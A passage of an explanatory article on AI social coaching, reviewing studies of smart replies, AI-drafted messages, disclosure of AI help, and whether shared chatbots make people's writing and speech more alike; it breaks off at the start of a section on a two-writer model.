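# AI Coaching and Users' Social Habits: Evidence of Change and Tests of Legitimate Influence

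## What AI social coaching is and why its influence is disputed

AI social coaching is any use of an AI system to improve or steer how a person deals with other people, whether the system supplies words, gives advice or runs practice conversations. Much of it takes place in general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which are built on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to produce fluent replies to almost anything a user types. Researchers have also built dedicated coaching programs, including some for volunteer counsellors. Researchers ask whether such coaching changes people in ways that outlast the conversation. Philosophers and designers also ask when a person whose habits have changed in this way would have grounds for complaint.

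An invented case helps distinguish the two. Maya works in a small office and avoids conflict. Her colleague Daniel has given her his half of a joint report a day late three times. Each time, she used her evening to finish the work and told him it was no trouble. One night she describes this to a chatbot and says she wants to become more direct.

### Three forms of help

The assistant could write to Daniel for Maya. This would be AI-mediated communication, in which an AI "operates on behalf of a communicator by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages". The term and definition come from Jeff Hancock, a communication researcher at Stanford, and two colleagues, as quoted in *From Content to Strategy* (Wan and Hwang, 2026). The definition covers everything from a smart reply, a short suggested response that the user sends with one tap, to a complete letter. Maya still has to judge whether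 the draft is fair and whether to send it. She also has to deal with what follows, and Daniel may well answer in person, when she has no draft to use.

Maya could instead ask for advice. In AI-guided communication, the AI suggests a strategy, such as apologising after an argument or holding one's ground, and the person chooses the words. Maya would also have to decide when to speak and find the courage to do it, but the AI would do part of the thinking for her. The 26 young adults whom Wan and Hwang interviewed usually began by asking the AI to analyse the situation, including what the other person might be feeling, and only then asked what to do. If Maya asks the AI to explain Daniel's behaviour, it has only her account of him to work from.

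For work messages, the interviewees liked ready-made wording because it was polite and free of errors. With friends, partners and family, they wanted ideas but wrote the words themselves because the AI's phrasing sounded like a machine. If Maya followed that pattern, she would ask for the draft, the form of help that gives her the least practice.

Rehearsal coaching gives Maya the most practice. The assistant plays Daniel while she tries out what she wants to say, then comments on her attempt. *Social Skill Training with Large Language Models* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2024) divides this work between an "AI Partner", which simulates the other person, and an "AI Mentor", which gives feedback grounded in an established body of knowledge such as conflict resolution. The researchers' own system, Rehearsal, lets a user act out a conflict, explore other ways the conversation might have gone,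 and get feedback on how to apply particular conflict strategies. Maya might learn that she apologised twice before making her request. She must then have the real conversation in the office, where Daniel may respond differently and her practice may not help. The paper compares current AI partners to untrained peers acting out roles they do not know well, and a simulated Daniel who gives way after two sentences would prepare her badly for the real one.

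Surveys from 2026 give a rough idea of how common each form is in the United States. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 adult citizens, 20% said they had used AI to write an email to someone, while 52% had not and would not consider it. Some of those emails will have gone to landlords and airlines, so the figure is at best a loose guide to personal messages. News outlets now cover whether using AI for personal messages is acceptable, as in ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026). The best figure for advice comes from the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), which found that 27% of adult internet users turn to AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, a broad group that includes people who only want amusement. Of this group, 53% agreed that they ask AI how to handle difficult situations with other people, which is about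 one in seven adult internet users. For rehearsal, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 24% of chatbot users had role-played a personal encounter in advance.

### What might change in Maya

Suppose Maya uses an AI assistant to write Daniel a firm, courteous message. The assistant has changed one message, which is the easiest kind of change to establish, because a researcher can compare texts that people wrote with the assistant against texts that similar people wrote without it. The difference may be gone by Maya's next email.

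A skill is something a user can do when she tries. To show that she has gained one, a researcher has to test her on a new conflict without the assistant, because repeating the one she practised would mostly test her memory. Even a good result wouldn't establish transfer, the term researchers use for a skill carrying over to real conversations.

Skill is also different from habit, which is what a person does in familiar situations without special effort. Maya may become able to speak plainly and still say "no trouble" every time. A single test, even a well-designed one, is weak evidence of habit. Better evidence would be a record of her ordinary conduct over weeks or months, drawn from messages, diaries or colleagues' reports, and continuing after the coaching had stopped.

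It is even harder to show that coaching has changed Maya's preferences, meaning what she wants or values. Coaching could make her more direct without changing them, since she wanted to be direct from the outset. It could also leave her caring less about other people's comfort, which she never asked for. From outside, a new preference looks much like a new belief or ability. Maya might speak up because she has learned that Daniel does not mind, which is a change in belief, or because she now has the words, which is a new skill. To show that her preferences have changed, one would need to compare what she chose and what she said she cared about, before and after coaching, in cases where she knew the same facts and found both courses of action equally easy.

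Finally, a character trait is a settled disposition that appears in many settings over years. If Maya had become a direct person, she would be direct with Daniel, her mother, and a doctor in a hurry. Evidence for such a change would need long follow-up, several kinds of situations, and reports from people who know her in addition to her own questionnaire answers. An experiment that lasts a few weeks can detect at most an early sign of the change.

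People who use these tools tend to describe the larger changes while offering evidence for the smaller ones. Jimmy, a 27-year-old automotive technician in Wan and Hwang's study, said that he had absorbed the AI's lessons and could now handle similar situations alone. He may be right, but nobody observed him doing so. Coco, a teacher, sounded like a good communicator when she used AI, but she wondered whether that was really her and whether it would last if she stopped. In the interviews, people who thought the AI had improved their relationships tended to use it less over time. Some said that they had learned what they needed, which is what we would expect if the skills had transferred. Others were cutting back because they feared dependence, and a usage log would not distinguish between the two reasons.

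### The dispute

The case for AI coaching starts from a shortage of opportunities to learn social skills. Ziems and colleagues point out that these skills need practice with someone else, that formal training is expensive and short of qualified coaches, and that practising with peers works only if the peers are experienced. Mistakes made on real people can have serious consequences. People with few connections also get fewer chances to learn, so the shortage widens existing inequalities. A chatbot is cheap, available at any hour and less embarrassing to ask; Jimmy said that asking other people for help made him feel he owed them a favour. Maya also sought out the coaching herself. Parents, managers and self-help books have always shaped how people behave, often uninvited, and it would be odd to object only when someone has asked for help.

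Maya's "more direct" leaves open how direct, with whom, and how much harm to Daniel would be acceptable. If she doesn't specify, the assistant falls back on its defaults, which amount to a view of good conduct. Wan and Hwang's participants agreed that the AI tended to recommend avoiding or calming conflict. Some thought this had strengthened their relationships, but a few suspected that it covered up deeper problems. That suspicion is serious for someone like Maya, because an assistant that leans towards harmony could help her continue her old habit with better wording. One interviewee, Maggie, had nearly the opposite experience. She found ChatGPT straightforward in what she took to be a Western way, and felt that it encouraged her to say what she wanted. A sample of 26 volunteers aged 19 to 30, 21 of them Chinese, cannot establish which tendency is more common. In both cases, the standard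 came from the tool, and users learned what it was by using it.

A human coach with a bias passes it on to a few dozen clients. Rainie and Anderson found that 43% of American adults had used ChatGPT in the week before their survey, and at that scale even a slight bias could matter. Hancock raised this concern in a 2020 interview with Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. If tools aim at an authoritative style, Hancock said, "everyone will be made to sound like older white males". In the interview's example, a young black woman uses such a tool on a job application. It may help her get past the reader's prejudice, while limiting her self-expression somewhat and reinforcing the status of the style she has borrowed. A poll of satisfied users could not settle whether such influence is legitimate, because it would measure their gains but not the wider harm. Hancock also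 asked whether an assistant that belongs to Google might have interests at odds with the user's. Maya, for example, would benefit most from no longer needing the coach, but a company that profits from regular use would prefer her to come back.

The two sides can accept each other's facts and still disagree. Much of their disagreement is empirical, and would shrink if researchers knew how long the effects last and whether shared tools make people more alike. The rest is a moral disagreement about when influence on a person's habits or character is legitimate, which here means that the person has no justified complaint about it. Philosophers have proposed several tests for this.

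### What a trial can establish

Users' own reports are poor evidence of whether AI coaching changes their social habits. Rainie and Anderson found that 18% of chatbot users thought AI had improved their social skills and 9% thought it had worsened them. But people are unreliable judges of their own tact, and they cannot know how they would have turned out without the tool. Comparing users with non-users is not much better. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers cautioned that they could not tell whether loneliness had led people to the AI, the AI had affected their social lives, or something else had caused both. Coaching raises the same difficulty, because people who seek out a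 coach have usually already decided to change and might have changed anyway.

A randomised trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide who receives the coaching. If a computer randomly assigns several hundred people like Maya either to a coach or to a control group without one, the two groups should be alike on average in motivation, age, shyness and everything else, including traits the researchers never thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance can explain, the coaching caused the difference.

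What a trial of AI coaching can show depends on what the control group does. If its members do nothing, any sort of practice might have worked as well as the coaching. If they read the same advice in a leaflet, the trial isolates what the conversation and feedback add. People know whether they have had a coach and may rate themselves more generously because of it, so judges who do not know which group a person belonged to are more reliable. Ziems and colleagues report that their Rehearsal system "significantly" helped learners in later unaided conflict, compared with control groups. Because the learners were tested later and without help, the result is evidence about a skill and not merely about a message. "Significantly" is a statistical term meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, though the difference could still be tiny.

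Researchers often report an effect size, written *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average). For example, if judges rate people's directness from 0 to 100, the coached group averages 56, the control group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 12, then *d* = (56 − 50) / 12 = 0.5. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, the average coached person scores higher than about 69% of the control group. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small (higher than about 58%) and 0.8 is large (about 79%). Because *d* has no units, researchers can use it to roughly compare trials that used different scales, but a *d* of 0.5 measured ten minutes after practice is much less meaningful than the same result six months later.

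An average can also hide individual changes. If a coach made timid people bolder and blunt people milder by equal amounts, the group's average would not change and *d* would be zero, even though every member had moved towards the middle. To detect homogenisation, a fall in the differences between how people express themselves, researchers have to compare the spread of scores in each group.

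## Smart replies: how one-tap suggestions changed tone and trust

Before chatbots could draft whole messages, people were already using AI to write short replies. Google had built smart replies into its email app, Inbox, and *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) reports that by 2016 users composed 10% of their replies on phones with them. The technology is now old, but because the suggestions are only a few words long and can be switched on or off, researchers could run unusually clean experiments on how AI wording affects a conversation.

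### How the system chose three replies

Kannan and colleagues, who were engineers at Google, had noticed that about a quarter of email replies ran to 20 words or punctuation marks at most. Their system first estimated whether an incoming email was likely to get a reply from a phone. It offered suggestions for only about 11% of messages, leaving out newsletters, open-ended questions and sensitive topics. For the rest, a neural network trained on real emails and the answers to them scored possible replies by how likely each was to follow the email. It built up the score word by word:

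P(reply | email) = P(word 1 | email) × P(word 2 | email, word 1) × P(word 3 | email, words 1 and 2) × …

The candidate replies came from a fixed list. The engineers compiled it from the most common sentences in users' mail, grouped the sentences by purpose (thanking, declining and so on) and had people check the groups.

Both steps favour short replies. No probability is greater than 1, so each extra word can only lower the product, and long sentences rarely recur often enough to get onto the list. The scores also favoured agreement. For the email "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", nine of the ten top-scoring replies were versions of yes, and the tenth was "What time?" The engineers thought that people might say yes more often by email and might refuse less directly. The second explanation matters because, if people accept in the same few words but refuse in many different ways, each refusal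 gets a low score even when refusals are common.

Google's engineers corrected for this. They penalised replies that would suit almost any email and removed any that served the same purpose as a higher-scoring one. If the top suggestions included an acceptance but no refusal, the system searched again among refusals only and put the best one third. The person invited to the meeting saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a later version with a similar rule. Users could therefore refuse with one tap, but the refusal usually came last, and the last position drew 20% of the taps, compared with 45% for the first.

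### When agreement is the wrong answer

A one-tap reply has room for a yes but not for the explanation that a polite no usually needs. In *I Can't Reply with That*, Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021) gave the example of a request to work over the weekend, with "Yes, absolutely" as a suggested reply. They worried that the suggestion might push people into agreeing, though they did not measure whether it did. Maya already tells Daniel that his late work is no trouble, and such a button would make it even easier for her to keep doing so.

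The researchers also measured how much the right reply depends on the relationship. They interviewed 15 employees of a technology company about suggestions that had gone wrong, then wrote 132 pairs of emails and replies, most of them based on suggestions from a commercial service. Each email appeared in versions from a supervisor, coworker, mentor, friend, parent or sibling, and 259 paid judges rated the replies. The judges rated replies to a supervisor least appropriate. They would have sent 35.6% of the replies unchanged to a supervisor and 39.6% to a parent.

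That gap is modest. The content of the reply mattered much more, and judges were harshest on replies whose emotion clashed with the email, such as "That's too bad" in answer to good news from the doctor. Robertson and colleagues chose the pairs because they looked troublesome, so the results don't measure how often real suggestions go wrong. When judges corrected replies, they were about seven times as likely to add words as to remove them, and they lengthened impolite replies the most.

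### Two experiments with live conversations

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) tested how smart replies affect the people on both ends of a conversation. Their paper, *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, appeared in *Scientific Reports* and covers 438 participants in one experiment and 582 in another. Hohenstein, DiFranzo and colleagues (2021) reported a total of 1,036 participants in a preprint with the same title.

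In the first experiment, 219 pairs of strangers from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, discussed how the site should handle unfairly rejected work. Each pair had to agree on three changes, which took about seven minutes. A computer randomly decided, separately for each person, whether to show Google's smart replies, so both, one or neither of the people in a pair had them. Nobody knew whether their partner had them. Afterwards participants rated how cooperative their partner had been and how well adjectives such as "friendly" and "gentle" described them, which gave a score for affiliation, or closeness. They also guessed how often their partner had used smart replies.

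People with the buttons did not have to tap them, and this complicates the analysis. Friendly people might tap more often, so a comparison of heavy and light users could mistake friendliness for an effect of the tool. Hohenstein and colleagues relied on the random assignment instead. They compared the ratings from participants whose partners had the buttons with the ratings from those whose partners did not. But even partners with the buttons typed most of their messages, so the researchers scaled the difference up:

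effect of use = difference in average rating ÷ difference in the share of messages that were smart replies

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that having the buttons raises the share of messages that are smart replies from 0 to 20% and the partner's rating by 2 points. The estimated effect is then 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 points for going from no smart replies to only smart replies, or 1 point for every ten percentage points. Economists call this an instrumental variable estimate. It assumes that the buttons affected the partner only through the smart replies sent, so the estimate would be wrong if seeing the suggestions also changed what people typed. The messages people typed themselves were not measurably more positive when they had the buttons, which gives the assumption some support.

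Smart replies made up 14.3% of messages, and having them available raised the number of messages sent per minute by 10.2%. Partners who used them more came across as more cooperative and closer, but not as more or less dominant. Each extra ten percentage points of use raised the closeness score by about 2.2 points, on a scale from roughly −14 to 14. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.7, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Participants also wrote more positively when their partner used more smart replies, even in the messages they typed themselves, which is consistent with people's tendency to answer cheerful messages cheerfully.

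The second experiment varied the emotional tone of the suggestions. Both people in each of 291 pairs received either Google's smart replies, only positive replies ("I can't agree more"), only negative replies ("No you are not") or no suggestions. Software then scored the tone of their conversations. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive suggestions (*d* = 0.35) or Google's (*d* = 0.32) did. Google's suggestions had much the same effect as the deliberately positive set, but conversations with them were not significantly more positive than conversations with no suggestions. The 2021 preprint had reported that they were, but the published version is the one to trust. The experiment therefore shows that a designer can make a conversation more negative by choosing negative suggestions, but it gives little support to the idea that ordinary smart replies make conversations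 more positive.

When the researchers removed the smart replies from the transcripts, the differences in tone almost disappeared, so most of the change was in the suggested text rather than in what people typed themselves.

### Why use helped and suspicion hurt

Participants' guesses about their partners complicate this fairly positive picture. The more a participant thought a partner had used smart replies, the less cooperative, less close and more dominant that partner seemed. This held even after Hohenstein and colleagues controlled for the partner's actual use.

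Both results can be true because people were bad at guessing whether their partners used smart replies. The correlation between suspected and actual use was 0.22, so actual use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in guesses. A partner could tap "Sounds good!" several times and seem pleasant because of the wording, without raising suspicion, while another who typed every word could be judged more harshly because they were wrongly suspected of using smart replies.

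The evidence for the two results also differs in strength, because participants were randomly assigned smart replies but not suspicion. Suspicion may have made participants dislike their partners, or partners who were already cold and curt may have attracted it. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, give some reason to take the second possibility seriously. They studied 75,777 chats with an Indian crisis helpline whose human counsellors worked without AI. The share of chats in which the client suspected an AI rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025, usually after unanswered questions or repetitive or impersonal replies. Automated messages at the start of some chats may explain part of the suspicion, but people who feel badly listened to now also seem to suspect that they are talking to an AI. When counsellors reassured clients directly, 55% became less suspicious.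 When counsellors returned to the client's problem without answering, about half of the clients pressed the point, grew frustrated or left.

### Newer tests with whole messages

In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) varied what they told 647 Americans about who wrote an email, to test whether belief in AI use causes the penalty. Each participant read an email from a fictional "Alex": a friend's thank-you, a nanny's application, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback. ChatGPT had written all of them. The researchers told one group that Alex had written every word, a second that a chatbot had, and a third that it could be either. They told the fourth group nothing about authorship, as in ordinary life. All participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence.

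Readers who knew about the AI judged Alex far more harshly than those who believed Alex had written the same text (*d* = 1.69, about twice what researchers conventionally call large). Mentioning the mere possibility of AI did some damage (*d* = 0.43). Saying nothing did none. Zhu and Molnar also worked out how likely the uncertain readers thought it was that an AI had written the email. If an uncertain impression is an average of the two certain ones, weighted by their probabilities, then:

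probability of AI = (uncertain − human) ÷ (AI − human) = (0.13 − 0.39) ÷ (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.2

Even after a reminder, readers put the chance of AI use at about one in five, although 46% of them had used such a tool for their own messages in the previous fortnight. *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports a second experiment, run seven months later with 654 people, which used text messages, a social media post and a dating profile. The results were the same, and heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than anyone else. Lower ratings of the sender's mental effort, and of how well the message reflected the sender's feelings, fully accounted for the penalty.

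Those senders were imaginary and had nothing at stake. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) found almost no penalty when money was involved. Across two experiments, 1,637 people played a game in which one player wrote a message asking for trust and the other decided how many points, each worth ten cents, to send. Some writers could use predictive text from a language model, and some readers learned whether they had. In the first experiment, neither the points sent nor the stated trust differed reliably between the groups. In the second, people who wrote alone earned slightly more points, but telling readers about the AI made no difference. Writers with AI earned more trust per minute of writing.

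The results probably differ because the readers wanted different things. A player deciding how many points to send wants to know whether the other person will return some, and a polished message is little evidence of that. A friend reading an apology wants to know whether the regret is real. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) argues that people take unaided thanks or remorse as a sign of strong feeling because expressing it takes effort, and that AI help removes that sign. In *The illusion of empathy* (2025), a small experiment with 40 people in each group, participants rated a message's authenticity before and after learning its source. The average rating fell from 3.78 to 2.08 when the source was an AI and from 3.80 to 2.15 when it was an unknown person, so a human ghostwriter lowered perceived authenticity about as much as an AI did.

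How much of the message the AI wrote may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. Purcell and colleagues found hints that messages with more AI text earned fewer points. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), however, found a penalty both for AI-assisted messages and for those written entirely by AI.

### Whether to disclose the help

Suppose that Maya snaps at Daniel and asks a chatbot to write her apology. If she says nothing, he will probably assume that she wrote it and think well of her, but if she tells him, he may well think less of it and of her. Hiding the chatbot's role is therefore better for her reputation as long as he does not find out. But he may find out, and Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, reports that people viewed disclosed use more favourably than secret use when they compared the two directly. Waiting to tell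 Daniel until he is suspicious would not avoid the loss of trust either. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments in which disclosure lowered trust whether or not people already suspected AI.

Maya also has more than her reputation to consider. Daniel will read the apology as evidence of what she feels, and if a chatbot supplied the feeling, she will have misled him about something he cares about. Disclosing AI use should do little harm when she is arranging a meeting, since nobody looks for sincerity there. For an apology, she would do better to take advice and write the words herself, as many of Wan and Hwang's interviewees did with friends and family. If she uses AI only to fix her grammar, she can say so, because in earlier research that Zhu and Molnar cite, readers were more forgiving of apologies when the AI had only translated or corrected them.

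None of this bears much on whether smart replies change people's habits. Hohenstein and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that they had studied anonymous strangers in a single contrived conversation and had measured only momentary impressions. They raised the question of whether personal styles might converge over time, which other researchers have since tested directly. But they did not test how people wrote the next day without the suggestions. Even during the conversations in the second experiment, the tone of the suggestions barely showed in what people typed themselves.

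## Whether shared assistants make people sound alike

Smart replies supplied a few words at a time and barely changed what people typed themselves. Chatbots write whole messages, and more than a billion people share a handful of them, so researchers have asked whether users are starting to sound alike. That question covers three claims that need separate evidence. The best supported is that texts people write with AI help resemble each other more than texts they write alone. A bolder claim is that people's unassisted language is converging too. Some words that chatbots use unusually often have spread into ordinary speech, but nobody has shown that speech as a whole has become less varied. There is hardly any direct evidence for the claim that matters most for social habits, which is that people are coming to treat each other in the same way, for instance by softening every complaint.

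### Texts written with an assistant

Language models generate text by predicting likely next words, which favours common phrasing. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review evidence that later training to make chatbots more helpful narrows their style further. They add that this style mostly reflects well-off, English-speaking populations. If they are right, people who accept a model's suggestions should drift towards that style, and those who start furthest from it could lose the most of their own.

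Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether a shared assistant makes people's writing more alike. They had 60 Indians and 58 Americans each write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen 65 of the 118 writers received autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In that group, the suggestions supplied about 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'.

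The researchers used software to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then scored how closely the lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match. Indian and American texts on the same topic scored 0.48 on average without suggestions and 0.54 with them (*d* = 0.44). Texts from the same country also became more alike, but by less. Each person's writing appears in dozens of these comparisons, so the paper's significance tests make the result look more certain than it is.

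Agarwal and colleagues also trained a simple program to guess each writer's country. It was right 90.6% of the time for unaided texts and 83.5% for texts written with suggestions. For the emails to a boss, which come closest to AI social coaching, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Since 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian, a program that always guessed "Indian" would have scored 55%. The suggestions therefore removed most of what distinguished an Indian request for leave from an American one, although the figures are rough because there were so few emails.

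The suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups, so corrected grammar does not explain the change. The Indians' writing also moved further towards unaided American writing (*d* = 0.22) than the Americans' writing moved towards unaided Indian writing (*d* = 0.12). One Indian participant who wrote alone described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali. Another, who had the suggestions, called the festival a time "filled with happiness and warmth", a description that would fit almost any holiday.

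The effect also seems to depend on how much of the writing people leave to the assistant. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to work alone and 55 to have a chatbot they could use as they liked. Of the 55, 28 generated less than 40% of their text with the chatbot, and the rest relied on it heavily. When the researchers plotted the essays by meaning, the heavy users' essays clustered in an area where no unaided essay fell, while the light users' essays were scattered among the unaided ones.

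The proportion of neutral essays was also 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without the chatbot. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people who had worked alone. Dissatisfaction is therefore unlikely to stop people from using AI in this way.

The trial randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been the most willing to let it write the essay, and they might have written something neutral without it.

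Abdulhai and colleagues partly answered the objection with a different test. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had drafted in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, along with experts' comments and the students' own revisions. They then had three AI models revise the same drafts using the same comments. Because the starting drafts were identical, differences between writers could not explain the results. The students made small changes that took their essays in various directions, while the models made larger changes that mostly pushed the essays in the same direction. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models removed between 31% and 56% of the pronouns, which took out much of the first-person voice. Some edits meant only to fix grammar changed the writer's conclusion. If Maya asks a chatbot to correct her apology to Daniel, she should check that it still means what she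 intended.

Texts can become more alike without any of them getting worse. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024) reports an experiment in which readers judged short stories more creative and better written when the writers had received ideas from a language model, but these stories were also more alike. Each writer could see the improvement in their own story but would have had to read many of the others to notice the similarity.

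These experiments probably overstate the effect on ordinary writing, where many people use AI sparingly or not at all. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals* (2026) examined research abstracts for traces of the author's native language. Those traces faded more when a language model rewrote every abstract than they did between the years before and after chatbots arrived. The researchers treat the rewriting result as an upper bound on the effect of current AI use.

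### Why a fashionable word is not a loss of variety

Public discussion of AI's influence on language has centred on words such as "delve", which early versions of ChatGPT used far more often than people did. A rise in such a word does not show that people have become more alike. Suppose that 90% of writers say "explore" and 10% say "delve". The chance that two randomly chosen writers use different words is then

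2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

If "delve" spreads to half the writers, the chance that two randomly chosen writers use different words rises to 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, so the group becomes more varied. Variety falls again only if "delve" then displaces "explore", with the chance returning to 18% when nine writers in ten say "delve". To know whether a group has lost variety, researchers have to measure how much its members differ, as well as how often they use a particular word.

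In *How Did Writing Change At CHI*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) measured the use of individual words and the variety of vocabulary in 14,262 papers from 44 editions of a conference on how people use computers. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 1.23. Vocabulary within papers became about 19% more varied on a standard measure between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026. The researchers concluded that the conference's prose had not homogenised.

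Varied vocabulary within each paper is weak support for that conclusion, because every author could adopt the same richer vocabulary. Something like this happened in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. The Indian writers used a wider range of words with AI suggestions than without them, which removed the difference in range between them and the Americans.

Kosch and colleagues' measure of shared phrasing is more informative. They drew equal samples of papers from each year and calculated the share of four-word sequences that appeared in more than one paper. This share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to 0.45% by 2025 and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The increase began in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and had disappeared by 2026, when AI use should have been most widespread. This is good evidence that writers were not increasingly repeating the same stock phrases. The measure would not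 detect writers adopting the same tone in different words.

### Speech without the assistant

Speech is better evidence than writing of changes in people's own language, because a paper may contain "delve" only because a chatbot wrote it. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, whose latest version covers episodes up to April 2026. They used software to select conversations that sounded unscripted, which left 824,634 episodes.

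The researchers then estimated how often speakers would have said "delve" if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. They combined words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, so that their use before November 2022 closely followed that of "delve". The later use of this combination, called a synthetic control, served as the estimate. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate, with a plausible range of 22% to 63%. The increase was around 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall.

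Use of "delve" then fell, and in the last six months of the data it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became a well-known sign of AI. OpenAI's newer models also use it less. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", have lasted better. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in speech, 13 of them clearly.

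However, words that ChatGPT tends to avoid did not become rarer. Speakers seem to have picked up some new favourites without giving up their old ones, so their vocabulary does not seem to have shrunk. The podcast results are good evidence that AI has influenced speech, but they do not show that speakers have become more alike.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether talking to a chatbot can change the words people use. They had 496 native English speakers play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", and randomly chose which synonym each person saw. The participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's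 vocabulary.

People copy each other's words to a similar degree, so the habit isn't new, but it is unusual for the same few systems to talk to so many people at once. However, the experiment tested memory after three minutes, and changing how one refuses a request is much harder than saying "mug" instead of "cup".

In a separate check, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, used 22 million words from 17 conversational podcasts to compare episodes from 2023 to 2025 with earlier ones, mostly from 2019 to 2021. Of 20 words that researchers associate with AI, 14 became more common and six less common, and the overall increase was moderate but statistically significant. The words' synonyms showed no clear trend. Use of "delve" rose by 47%, but speakers said it fewer than five times per million words in both periods, so chance could explain the difference.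 "Crucial" and "realm", also associated with AI, became significantly less common.

Their study had no synthetic control, and the researchers left open whether AI had caused the rise. *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, published by the Reuters Institute, quotes Juzek as saying that "causality is really hard to show". Yakura and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence of causation, because the AI-favoured words began to climb around ChatGPT's release and showed no such climb when the researchers tested earlier dates. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago who was not involved in that research, told Scientific American that counting words works for now, but that as models improve, researchers may have to look at sentence structure and how people present ideas.

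A few experiments have tested whether people's responses stay more alike after they stop using an assistant, but they mostly studied ideas. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people who had received strategies from a language model kept producing more similar ideas when they worked alone. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports a similar result 30 days later. Participants who had used ChatGPT were no longer more creative than the comparison group, but their ideas were still more alike. Thinking of unusual uses for an object is very different from talking to a colleague, and *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), which examined coached conversation directly, found that participants' replies did not become homogeneous.

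### How people treat one another

Two people can share a vocabulary and still behave differently, so studies of manner, such as warmth or hostility, are more relevant to social habits than studies of words. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes group discussions in which one version of an AI assistant suggested warmer messages than another. With the warmer version, the messages people wrote themselves also became more positive. This carry-over was stronger than the one Hohenstein and colleagues saw with smart replies. But the assistant was still running, and people may have been answering friendly messages in kind. A warmer average also would not show that people had become more alike, since everyone could become a little warmer while the differences between them stayed the same.

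In *How Human is AI* (2026), the way people treated a chatbot affected how they wrote to a person later in the same session. Some participants blamed ChatGPT for poor work, and others encouraged it to feel proud. All then drafted an email to a subordinate who had overlooked a required product test. Those who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more hostile emails, and judging by the averages and spreads, the difference was large (*d* of roughly 0.8). The result doesn't show that AI makes people sound alike, because the effect made the two groups write differently.

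Advice is a more plausible way for assistants to make people's manners alike. If millions of people followed the conciliatory advice that Wan and Hwang's interviewees described, they might handle quarrels more similarly while still using their own words. Counting words or shared phrases could easily miss that similarity. A proper test would randomly assign people to use an assistant for some months, then check whether they differ less from one another in directness or warmth during unaided conversations than people in a control group do.

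### A model of two writers

Without such a test, a mathematical model can at least show what would make people converge. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) developed one in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*. Their work consists of theory and computer simulations, and they did not estimate any of the model's quantities from real writers. The model also leaves out friends, books, colleagues and every other influence on how people write.

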